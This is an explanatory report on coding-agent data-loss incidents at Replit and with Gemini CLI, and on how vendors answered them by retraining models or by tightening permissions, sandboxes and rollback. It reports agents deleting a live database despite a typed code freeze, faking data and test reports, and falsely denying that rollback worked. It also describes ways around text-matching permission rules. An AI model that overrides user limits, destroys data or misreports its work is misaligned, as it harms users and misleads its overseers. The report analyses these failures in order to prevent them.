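# Retraining models or tightening agent harnesses: how vendors repaired coding agents after failures

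## How coding agents work and what went wrong in July 2025

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by issuing commands and file edits, which a program carries out for it. People use these agents to write applications, fix bugs, tidy folders and manage databases. Many users describe the result they want in plain English and leave the work to the agent, which is called vibe coding. The main products discussed here are Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Gemini CLI from Google, and the agent inside Replit, an online service where people build and host applications. These agents can also run destructive commands. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live database, and within days Gemini CLI destroyed most of the files in a user's project.

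After a failure of this kind, a vendor can retrain the model, changing its numerical weights so that it behaves differently. Or it can leave the weights alone and change the harness, which is all the software around the model, including its tools, standing instructions, permissions and user interface.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove the test files that a project no longer needs. The user's message first goes to the harness, which adds the vendor's standing instructions (the developer message), the conversation so far and a description of the available tools, then sends all the text to the model. The model replies with more text, which doesn't itself change anything on the disk but may include a request, in a fixed format, to run a command, such as one that removes a folder called "old_tests".

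Depending on its settings, the harness runs the command, prompts the user for approval first, or blocks it. If the command runs, the harness adds the output, including any error message, to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then proposes another command or writes a closing message to the user. One request can lead to dozens of these rounds.

Google describes Gemini CLI as two local programs. The client handles the user's side in the terminal, and the core sends requests to the Gemini models and manages the tools for file operations, shell commands and web fetching. The model never accesses the disk directly, and its only information about the disk is the text that the harness passes back. If an error message goes missing, or the model's next output doesn't account for it, every later step is based on a false premise.

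The repairs act at different points in this loop. Retraining changes the model itself, which should then request dangerous commands less often. A new developer message is meant to change the model's requests too, but it changes what the model reads and leaves the weights alone. Permission modes, approval prompts, planning-only modes and automated reviewers (second models that vet the first one's commands) affect whether the harness runs a proposed command. Sandboxes and separate databases limit what a command can reach when it runs. Checkpoints save a state that the user can restore after damage occurs.

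Users have some control over the decision step. Fortune (2026) described settings in Claude Code that determine when and how often the agent checks back before it acts. The article reported that an automated clean-up had erased the production system of a user named Grigorev after a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev wrote afterwards that he had let the agent make and execute the changes end to end, which removed the safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. The model and the harness may have been the same the day before, but a person was watching less of the loop when the deletion happened.

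A harness is also ordinary software and has its own bugs. Zhang, Dai and colleagues studied engineering defects in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI using the tools' public issue trackers, and noted that there is little empirical work on how reliable these products are. A failure can therefore start in either the model or the harness, and a vendor can sometimes fix a problem in one by changing the other.

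### Replit: a freeze that existed only as text

Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he blogged about his experience with Replit on 12 July 2025. By SaaStr's own account, the work took more than 100 hours over nine days, and CPO Magazine reported that about a week of it cost him $607 in usage on top of his subscription. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes his complaints that, before the deletion, the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports and misreported a unit test (a small automatic check of one piece of code).

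The Stack reported that Lemkin's agent ran on a combination of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from Anthropic. Replit had built the harness around them, so it could rewrite the harness over a weekend, but it depended on Anthropic for a new release of either model.

By the ninth day Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a system. Access controls usually back up a freeze, but Lemkin's consisted of instructions typed to the agent, eleven of them in capital letters by SaaStr's count. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the rule that there should be no more changes "without explicit permission". Replit offered no setting to make the harness enforce this, and SaaStr called a true freeze "simply impossible" within Replit's architecture. The freeze entered the loop as part of the model's input, and the harness's decision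 step did not take it into account.

Then some database queries came back empty, and the agent issued commands that wiped live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Replit acknowledged, in an announcement excerpted by PulseAugur, that its applications had until then used a single database for development and live customer data, which is why the commands could reach the live records. Lemkin's team had assumed that development and live data were kept separate.

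The agent's explanations after the event deserve less weight than the press gave them. When it was asked what had happened, its replies included the claim that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and a rating of 95 out of 100 for the severity of its own conduct. A model generates such text in response to the question, and the text may not describe what produced the earlier commands. Even the count of lost records first appeared in one of the agent's replies, though SaaStr later used the same figures. The Stack also noted that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" may have been a grand word for a project he had put together quickly to test the product. But Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the central fact that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, and he called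 this unacceptable.

The second failure came when Lemkin tried to recover his data. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. Both statements were false. Replit's quick-start documentation, which The Stack quoted, described a rollback that returns an application to an earlier checkpoint and also reverts database changes. Lemkin tried it anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that ITPro reproduced. Fortune reported at the time that he had recovered the data manually, which is consistent with his post if he started the rollback himself. According to SaaStr, the agent's answer nearly prevented the recovery. No approval prompt or sandbox would have caught that answer, because it was a message to the user and contained no command to block.

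### What Masad announced, and what existed

TechTarget reported that Masad replied on 20 July, two days after Lemkin posted about the deletion. His reply covered four repairs at very different stages.

Of the new measures, the separation of development and production databases was the furthest along. Masad wrote that Replit had "started rolling out" the separation over the weekend, "to prevent this categorically". Tessl reported that the feature arrived on the Monday, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it as a beta. SaaStr said existing applications would move to the new arrangement later. According to Replit's current documentation, every published application still gets a production database separate from the one the developer works on, although users of older development databases have to turn on creation of the production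 database themselves when they publish.

At least the core of one-click restore already existed. Masad described it in the present tense, as something Replit had, and the quick-start documentation supports this. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of Replit's blog posts, nonetheless lists a comprehensive checkpoint and rollback system among the month's new features, and SaaStr described an existing system that Replit had strengthened. It is hard to determine how much of it was new in July, but a working restore was clearly available on the day Lemkin needed one.

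Replit repaired the agent's access to documentation because the agent had given a false answer about rollback. Masad explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs" and that a fix was on its way to users. Plushcap also mentions that Replit improved the agent's ability to consult documentation before responding. The repair is meant to change what the model writes, but it is a harness repair because it changes the model's input and not its weights. SaaStr hoped that the agent would now "presumably" describe the recovery options correctly. That caution is fair because a model can still give a wrong answer when the right documentation is in its input.

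Masad said Replit was "actively working on" a planning or chat-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes with the agent while the agent makes none. Replit (2025) listed Plan mode as a new feature in its changelog of 5 September, almost seven weeks later. Some early coverage overstated what he had said. Tom's Hardware concluded from the same statement that a code freeze should now "actually stick", and SaaStr at one point counted planning-only modes among the changes already made, though it described them correctly elsewhere. A planning mode would have let Lemkin keep asking questions during his freeze, but it does not enforce a typed instruction to freeze. A user who gives that instruction and stays in the mode that can edit is relying on the model to comply.

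Masad also said that staging environments (copies of an application for rehearsing changes) were "in the works", and CPO Magazine reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and an internal postmortem. None of the announced repairs involved retraining, but the models were not Replit's own, so this is weak evidence about what Replit would have preferred. Lemkin told Fortune that the changes were "good, important steps on a journey".

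### Gemini CLI: a folder that was never there

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the second accident to 21 July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI. He described himself as a curious product manager, not a developer, according to a Mashable report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. He wanted to rename the folder that held his earlier Claude experiments and move its contents into a new folder.

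The fullest account of what followed is WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025). The agent correctly reported that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and reasonably proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent issued the move commands as though the folder existed.

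According to Gupta's analysis, moving a file to a nonexistent folder on Windows renames the file to the folder's intended name instead. Suppose three files, a, b and c, are moved one at a time to a missing folder called "archive". The first move renames a to "archive". The second overwrites that file with b, and the third overwrites it with c. However many files are moved, only the last one survives.

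Vanlightly, who read the transcript, reports in his essay *Remediation* that after the moves, the agent listed the contents of the old folder, found nothing there and declared this stage of the work complete. But the old folder would have been empty whether the moves had succeeded or failed as they did here. Listing the destination would have shown which had happened. Gupta's analysis called the missing step a "read-after-write" check, in which the agent reads back the result of each change before building on it.

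When Gupta asked the agent to undo the operation, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed and failed to find them. It then produced a long apology, including a statement that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project directory. A wider search would not have recovered the overwritten files, which were not stored anywhere else.

The overwriting is only a likely reconstruction. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, a reader quotes Gupta's caveat that he had almost no knowledge of how the Windows command-line tool works and that an AI system had helped him analyze and write up the explanation. It is also unclear whether the model or the harness was at fault. The fault lay with the model if its next proposal didn't account for an error message the harness had returned, and with the harness if it lost the message. In either case, a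 model trained to inspect a new folder before filling it would have been safe.

Gupta reported the loss in Gemini CLI's public issue tracker, as issue 4586. Neither WinBuzzer nor the AI Incident Database records an answer from Google, and no specific repair can be traced to the issue. Gemini CLI version 0.1.14, released on 25 July, four days after the accident, fixed a separate security flaw. SC Media reported that the flaw could let the tool run hidden commands and send a user's data elsewhere. The security firm Tracebit had reported it on 27 June, more than three weeks before Gupta lost his files. The OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks*, an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, conflates the two problems by presenting Google's "urgent patches" as the response to both. In its statement on the security flaw, Google stressed the sandboxes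 that Gemini CLI supports, but Tracebit noted that the tool ran without one by default.

### Three factors of expected loss

The two accidents went wrong at several points, and a repair that would have helped at one of them might have done nothing at another. It helps to write the loss as a product:

expected loss = destructive attempts × share not blocked × damage not recovered

A destructive attempt is any proposed command or edit that would delete or overwrite data the user wants to keep. The share not blocked is the fraction of those attempts that get past every check and boundary. The damage not recovered is the average loss per unblocked attempt after the user has restored what can be restored.

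| Factor | Repairs that mainly lower it |
|---|---|
| Destructive attempts | Retraining; a better developer message |
| Share not blocked | Permission modes, approval prompts, planning-only modes, automated reviewers, sandboxes, separate databases |
| Damage not recovered | Checkpoints and rollback; access to accurate documentation about them |

Separate databases count as a block because a deletion aimed at live data fails, but the same command may still wipe the development copy, where there is usually less to lose.

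In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 200 destructive actions in a year across all its users, 10 percent of them get through, and each of the resulting 20 accidents costs $5,000 after recovery. The expected loss is 200 × 0.10 × $5,000, or $100,000. Retraining that halves the number of attempts would reduce the loss to $50,000, as would a better check that halves the share that get through. A restore function that recovers nine tenths of the damage would reduce it to $10,000 by itself. All three together would reduce it to 100 × 0.05 × $500, or $2,500.

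The example assumes that each repair changes only one of the three factors, but real repairs often change more than one. Suppose that ten of the 20 accidents cost $1,000 each and ten cost $9,000 each, still averaging $5,000. A reviewer that catches only the $1,000 accidents halves the share not blocked, as before, but the average damage of the rest rises to $9,000, so the total falls only to $90,000. A vendor that reports a lower miss rate (the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through) has therefore not shown how much losses fell. Nor does a drop in dangerous attempts after retraining show this, if a check would have stopped most of those attempts anyway.

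In Lemkin's case, the first factor failed despite eleven warnings, and the second didn't help because nothing separated the command from the live data, but the third saved him. The third did not save Gupta, whose case also shows how hard the second can be to improve. A move command looks harmless, and his became destructive only because a folder was missing, so a person or model checking the text of each command could easily have approved it.

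Vanlightly argues that recovery needs to be planned separately from prevention and may have to happen entirely outside the agent, because an agent that is wrong about what is on the disk will still be wrong when it attempts the repair. The Gemini transcript supports him, and the Replit case shows that an agent's advice about recovery can be wrong too. Replit's rollback worked, but if Lemkin had believed the agent's claim that it wouldn't and never tried it, he would have lost the whole database.

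## Retraining models to avoid destructive actions

Retraining aims to reduce the number of destructive attempts, the first factor of expected loss. If a model never proposes a dangerous deletion, there is nothing for a check to stop or a backup to undo. Replit could not retrain the models behind its agent itself because they came from Anthropic, but OpenAI makes both Codex and the models it runs. Since November 2025, OpenAI has reported a retraining method for one kind of destructive action, along with test scores, in its system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for new models.

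### Training with a simulated user

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each complete attempt, called a rollout, receives a score. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in high-scoring rollouts more likely. For a coding agent, the score might depend on whether the finished code passes its tests. Developers don't have to write a rule for every situation, but the model gets no practice in situations that never come up during training.

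According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a rollout. Suppose an agent is halfway through rewriting a payment form when the user opens one of the same files and corrects a tax rate. If the agent mistakes the correction for damage and restores the older version of the file, it erases the user's fix. The card doesn't explain why the models did this. One plausible reason is that only the agent edited the files in earlier training, so any unexpected change really was a mistake or clutter.

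To correct the fault, OpenAI added a simulated user, which it called a "user model", to the reinforcement learning. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and the agent received a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI then built the destructive actions evaluation to test whether the training had worked.

OpenAI did not publish the size of the reward or how it weighed against the reward for finishing the task. Their relative size affects which behavior training reinforces. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for working code, and it succeeds in 80 percent of attempts when it first reverts the user's edit but in only 70 percent when it works around the edit. Reverting then earns 0.1 points more on average, so training reinforces it unless the bonus for leaving the edit alone is large enough to offset that difference. With a bonus above 0.1 points, training reinforces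 working around the edit instead. The agent must still earn points for working code, because it could otherwise get the full bonus by giving up at the first conflict.

The same card lists commands that a simple request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead to. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it. The others belong to Git, the program that most developers use to record versions of their code. `git clean -xfd` removes files that Git isn't tracking, `git reset --hard` discards changes not yet saved as a version, and a forced push can overwrite the shared history on a server.

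All of these have ordinary uses. An agent can safely run `git reset --hard` to discard a failed experiment if every unsaved change is its own, but if some of the changes are the user's, the command destroys the user's work. A check based only on the command's text can't distinguish the two cases. Restricting the agent to the project folder doesn't help either, because the user's edits are in that folder. This is a good reason to retrain the model first to fix this fault, since an agent that keeps track of who changed what can avoid the mistake and still use the command.

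### The scores from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.6

OpenAI reports the test result as a number between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The number is probably the share of test runs in which the agent destroyed nothing it should have kept.

| Model | Score first published | Avoidance score | Repair reported for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | November 2025 | 0.66 | None |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 0.70 | None |
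| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | Training with a simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | The same training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | The same training and new instructions in the harness |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | Training to undo only its own changes |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | Training to undo only its own changes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | Training to do without extra cautionary instructions |
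| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 | As for Sol |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 | As for Sol |

The first two rows are a baseline. OpenAI's card for GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, has no section on destructive actions between prompt injection and the company's framework for severe risks, so the 0.66 probably comes from a later run on the new test. The score rose by 0.04 with GPT-5.1-Codex, before OpenAI had announced any repair. It rose another 0.05 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but OpenAI had also updated the base model and published no comparison of the same model trained with and without the simulated user, so the training may account for all of the 0.05 or little of it.

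OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that the next model scored only 0.01 higher after the same kind of training. The largest increase, 0.12, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company trained this model with the simulated user too, but it also added instructions to the Codex CLI, the terminal version of Codex. The instructions were meant to make the model resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Because they are a harness repair, any drop in the work Codex users lost after February 2026 can't be attributed to training alone.

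The test scores have the same problem. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that for earlier cards it had evaluated models, as well as deployed them, with additional prompting against overwrites, but it doesn't identify the models. If GPT-5.3-Codex was one of them, as seems likely, the biggest gain in the table coincided with a change in the model's prompt.

OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwrites without the extra prompting, and Sol, the largest, scored 0.83. Users soon complained of deletions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the attempt to build the protection into the model but called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards". Still, Sol's score is probably the clearest public evidence of what training achieves with less help from instructions.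 It is well above GPT-5-Codex's 0.66, though ten months of general improvement in the models must have contributed to the gain.

Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI scored GPT-5.5 at 0.90 in April and 0.88 in July, and noted that such comparison values come from recent snapshots of the older models and may shift slightly. None of the cards gives the number of test runs or a margin of error. With 100 runs per model, two equally good models scoring around 0.75 could easily differ by as much as 0.12 by chance. With 1,000 runs, a gap above 0.04 would be rare. The increase from 0.75 to 0.76 is therefore too small to show improvement in either case, and the earlier increase from 0.70 to 0.75 would be convincing only if the test was large.

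OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. The same claim appears in OpenAI's safety overview for the model. The claim refers to tests of web browsing and professional computer work, so the result can't simply be added to the series in the table.

### What the test covers

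OpenAI designed and ran this test and chose how to report it. The test also closely resembles the training, since in both a user's edits get in the agent's way. OpenAI explained how some of its other tests related to the training data. It reported that its cyber-safety test for GPT-5.2-Codex used data that did not overlap with the training set. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that OpenAI's prompt injection tests came from the same data as the training and so couldn't show how the model would handle new attacks. OpenAI made no such statement about the destructive-action scores, and part of the gain could come from the model's familiarity with this kind of test.

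The scores don't measure the rate of accidents in ordinary use either. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi pointed out that GPT-5.3-Codex's 88 percent avoidance still leaves 12 percent non-avoidance. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't mean that 12 percent of sessions end in lost work, because OpenAI describes the user changes in the test as "adversarially injected", meaning that the testers plant them where they are likely to cause trouble. If a similar conflict arose in one ordinary session out of 50, and the agent mishandled 12 percent of those conflicts, about one session in 400 would end with an overwrite. Conflicts could be much more frequent for a developer who edits alongside the agent all day, and very rare for someone who leaves it alone overnight.

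Neither of the July 2025 accidents involved a conflicting edit, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a model will be more careful with databases and missing folders, although learning to respect a user's edits might have that effect.

An agent can also avoid every destructive action by doing nothing, so in July 2026 OpenAI added a second measure, which counts a run as a success only if the agent finishes the task correctly and overwrites nothing it should have kept. On this measure GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. Assuming that both measures cover the same runs, Sol kept the user's data but failed the task in about 39 percent of them. The tasks were hard, so these results don't represent everyday work. Still, they show that a good avoidance score can come partly from runs in which the agent achieved nothing useful. Sol also matched GPT-5.5 in work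 completed safely, despite its lower avoidance score.

An attacker can also trigger destructive commands through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. OpenAI says the possible results include deleting all the files on a computer or in a database. It trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to ignore such instructions, and the model resisted every attack in the coding test, while its predecessor resisted 98 percent. OpenAI's examples of those attacks were mild, such as attempts to stop the task or make the model output the word "HACKED!", so the result is only indirect evidence of how the model would handle an attack meant to delete data.

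### Undoing its own work and nothing else

Undoing a long piece of work is harder than leaving a single edit alone. An agent might spend hours changing thirty files while the user improves five of them, and then the user might ask it to undo everything it did. Restoring all thirty files to their starting state would be quick but would erase the user's improvements. The agent has to know which changes are its own, even in the files they both edited.

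To handle this situation, OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to revert its own changes after long rollouts while protecting simulated user work, even without instructions to protect it. OpenAI published results for that model and its predecessors in March 2026, and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) added results for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Kept the user's work intact | Undid all of its own changes correctly |
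|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the main test, but on long clean-up jobs it preserved the user's work in only 8 percent of runs. It also did worse on these jobs than GPT-5.2-Codex, which it had easily beaten on the main test. Training with a simulated user may have raised its main score, but the benefit evidently did not carry over to long clean-up jobs.

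The rise from 0.08 to 0.53 is larger than any step on the main test, and it came when OpenAI trained for exactly this task. This is the best evidence in the cards that retraining can repair a specific destructive behavior. It is not conclusive, because GPT-5.4 Thinking differed from the earlier Codex models in other ways, and OpenAI again published no version of the model without the training. GPT-5.5 undid its own changes perfectly in about half the runs, up from 18 percent, but it still failed to preserve the user's work in 43 percent of runs. OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test, so ordinary clean-up should go better.

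### What happened in OpenAI's own traffic

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also ran a test closer to ordinary work. It took real coding sessions from inside the company, cut each one off at a fixed point, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each continue from there. A simulator produced the responses of outside tools so that a bad command could do no real damage. A monitoring model then rated the final turn for misbehavior from 0 to 4. To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI asked another model to pick out the original session from each pair of original and simulated sessions. It chose correctly 52.5 percent of the time, close to chance.

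Both models received a rating of 3 in 0.01 percent of cases, and neither ever received a 4. The GPT-5.6 card, which uses a similar but not identical scale, defines level 3 as behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Its examples include deleting data from cloud storage without asking, but also disabling a monitoring system and uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

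Milder misbehavior was slightly more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI lists increases in acting as though existing work was the model's own, ignoring the user's limits on what it could change, and taking action when the user had only asked a question. The first is very close to the fault that the simulated user was supposed to correct, yet it became more common in the model with the highest avoidance score in the series. Both results can be right, because a planted edit in a test differs from a colleague's half-finished file in a real project, which is the situation that matters to users.

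The monitor found the problem in 97.6 percent of repeated checks on 21 real transcripts that staff had rated at level 3. On 63 borderline transcripts, it gave a rating of 3 or higher 69 percent of the time. OpenAI cautions that these sessions may differ from those of outside customers.

### Small chances over long runs

A low failure rate per action can still produce frequent accidents when an agent takes thousands of actions. Let p be the chance that one action is a destructive mistake. The chance that a single action is safe is then 1 − p, and if the actions are independent of one another, the chance that n actions in a row are all safe is (1 − p)^n. So:

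chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1 in 10,000 and n at 10,000, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. An agent that takes 50 actions per request reaches 10,000 actions after 200 requests, or four working weeks at ten requests a day. After 1,000 actions the chance is only about 10 percent, so a user could work with the agent for days and reasonably conclude it was safe.

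The value of p here is an assumption. The 0.01 percent in OpenAI's traffic test is the same size, but that rate is for the final turns of sampled sessions and includes every kind of serious misbehavior. The rate of destructive mistakes per command could be much lower.

The formula also gives an estimate of how far retraining would have to lower p. The failure rate on the main test fell from 34 percent for GPT-5-Codex to 10 percent for GPT-5.5. If training cut the everyday rate by the same proportion, p would fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 34,000, and the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 actions would drop from 63 to about 25 percent. Users would benefit greatly, but a quarter of them would still lose something over the same four weeks. To get the chance below 1 percent, p would have to be about 1 in a million, a hundredth of its starting value.

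Mistakes are probably not independent, partly because they come in clusters. Gemini CLI destroyed one file after another because all of its move commands relied on the same false assumption about a folder. If mistakes always came in bursts of ten, an average of 1 mistake per 10,000 actions would mean one burst per 100,000 actions, and the chance of a burst within 10,000 actions would be about 10 percent. Fewer users would have an accident than the formula predicts, but each accident would do more damage.

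The risk also differs between users. If one user in ten works in a way that makes p ten times higher and the rest face no risk, the average is still 1 in 10,000. Almost everyone in the risky group, or about 10 percent of all users, will have an accident within 10,000 actions. Some of the differences come from the harness. OpenAI found in tests that GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to go beyond its instructions could be more pronounced when the system prompt stressed persistence. A company that tells its agents never to give up may therefore face a much higher p than the average.

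The chance of a mistake may also change during a run. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to work through compaction, which carries forward a condensed record of the task when the model's input fills up, so that a single task can run to millions of tokens (the small units of text a model reads and writes). If the record omits that the user edited a certain file or has forbidden changes, later actions are riskier than earlier ones. A failure rate measured in short sessions would then understate the rate in long ones.

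### Failures with no command to block

Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that rollback would not work. A permission system that checks only commands can't catch a false statement like this, or an agent's claim that it ran tests it never ran or has a backup that doesn't exist. Such errors matter for data loss because users act on what the agent reports, and a user who believes a backup exists may delete the original. To prevent these errors, a vendor has to change what the model writes.

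Some evidence suggests that newer models are more honest about their own work. OpenAI estimated from simulated ChatGPT conversations that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent whether it had completed its work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5. The model also made far fewer empty promises to keep working after its turn had ended. These results don't cover false statements about a product's recovery functions. Even a well-trained model can still be wrong about a rollback feature if it has never seen the documentation. The remedy in that case is to give the model better access to the documentation, as Replit chose to do.

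OpenAI has also combined training with written instructions to make models ask the user to confirm risky steps when operating a computer. Before GPT-5.4 Thinking, it trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow whatever confirmation policy appears in its instructions, so that OpenAI can correct the policy quickly if a problem turns up and developers can adapt it to their own products. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.94 on the general confirmation test, the same as GPT-5.2 Thinking under the older arrangement, so the added flexibility did not visibly weaken the behavior. The approach still depends on the model's compliance, as Lemkin's typed freeze did, but OpenAI has trained the model to comply with these policies and measured whether it does.

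Rewarding a model for asking more often can lead it to ask when it doesn't need to. OpenAI counts unnecessary requests for confirmation as misbehavior, and one category in the GPT-5.6 tests covers agents that use requests for permission to avoid tasks they could carry out. Training has to reduce both these requests and destructive actions taken without approval, but a model that learns to ask less may also stop asking in some cases where the user would have said no.

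## Permission modes, approval prompts and planning-only modes

Even after training, whether an agent asks before a risky step depends on the model's output. Permission settings move that decision to the harness and lower the share of destructive attempts that are carried out.

### Allow, ask and refuse

In Claude Code, allow rules let an action run, ask rules trigger an approval prompt, and deny rules block the action. According to Anthropic, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If a company denies every command that begins with `aws`, the program for controlling Amazon's cloud services, and a developer allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks the listing. Nobody can weaken the company's rule by adding an exception elsewhere, so a company that wants an exception has to rewrite the rule.

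If no rule matches an action, the permission mode determines whether the harness runs it, requires approval or blocks it.

Claude Code enforces permissions outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, instructions in a prompt affect only what the model tries to do. Lemkin's code freeze on Replit was such an instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any boundary that has to hold, because a boundary that the user only typed in the conversation can disappear when the harness condenses older messages.

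But these rules match the text of a command, and the same action can be written in many ways. A rule against `git push` doesn't catch `git -C . push`, which does the same thing, and Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary. Claude Code splits joined commands, so permission to run the tests doesn't extend to a line that runs the tests and then deletes a folder. But it can't separate out the inner command for every program that takes another command as its input. A rule that allows anything after `devbox run`, which starts commands in a prepared development environment, also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which is meant to delete the current folder.

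Rules can also outlast the situation that prompted them. If a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command, Claude Code normally saves the approval permanently for that project, but the same answer for a file edit lasts only until the session ends.

### Default settings in the four tools

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed approval to write files, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this the simplest possible defense. Anthropic thought it workable because the typical user was a developer who could read a shell command and judge the risk. But users couldn't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

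That arrangement is now called Manual mode and is no longer the usual default. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode, in which an automated reviewer makes the decisions that users previously made. By November Anthropic had extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organizations under its configuration for health data.

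Codex controls permissions through two settings. The sandbox mode limits the files and network addresses that a command can reach, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask the user. Under the defaults described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. For a folder without version control, Codex recommends read-only mode, which makes sense because the folder has no earlier versions to restore.

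An agent that never asks for approval isn't necessarily dangerous, because its sandbox is a separate setting. With a read-only sandbox and the approval policy `never`, Codex can inspect a project overnight but can't change a file. OpenAI defines Full Access as `never` with no sandbox, which lets the agent delete anything its user can. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users have to turn on Full Access in the settings before it appears in the menu, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page. A configuration that OpenAI published for its own use of Codex allows only the read-only and project-folder sandboxes.

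Codex also always requires approval before using a tool that a connected outside service has labeled as destructive. This protection depends on the connector's author. For example, a database connector's delete function would trigger a prompt under this rule only if the author had labeled it as destructive.

The evidence for Gemini CLI is weaker. codenote's *Giving AI Coding CLIs Full Permission to Run Autonomously*, a comparison on a personal blog, reports that Gemini CLI asks before every file write and command unless the user relaxes the settings. The blog makes the same claim about Codex, which conflicts with OpenAI's documentation, so its account of Gemini CLI deserves some caution. If that account is right, Gupta could have refused each of the harmless-looking move commands, unless he had relaxed the settings.

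Replit users can choose between letting the agent build and Plan mode, which Replit added after Lemkin's accident.

### One deletion in each mode

Suppose the agent proposes `rm -rf old_tests`, which deletes a folder of tests inside the project. The table shows how the modes in OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* handle that command if the user has written no rules of their own.

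| Tool and mode | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | The user sees an approval prompt |
| Claude Code, acceptEdits | The command runs |
| Claude Code, plan | The automated reviewer decides, or the user if auto mode is unavailable |
| Claude Code, auto | The automated reviewer decides |
| Claude Code, dontAsk | Claude Code refuses |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | The command runs |
| Codex, read-only with approvals | The user sees an approval prompt |
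| Codex, default | The command runs, because the folder is inside the project |
| Codex, Auto-review | The command runs without review, for the same reason |
| Codex, Full Access | The command runs |

The acceptEdits mode in the second row lets the agent run `rm`, `mv` and `cp` inside the project folder without asking, which users may not expect from a name that suggests only changes to the text of files. Anthropic intends the mode for users who review the changes afterwards, for example with Git. That works for files that Git tracks, but if the agent deletes a file that Git has never recorded, the comparison won't show the loss.

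The Codex default has a similar gap, since it protects the rest of the computer better than it protects the project. But it keeps Git's folder read-only, so versions the user has already committed should survive.

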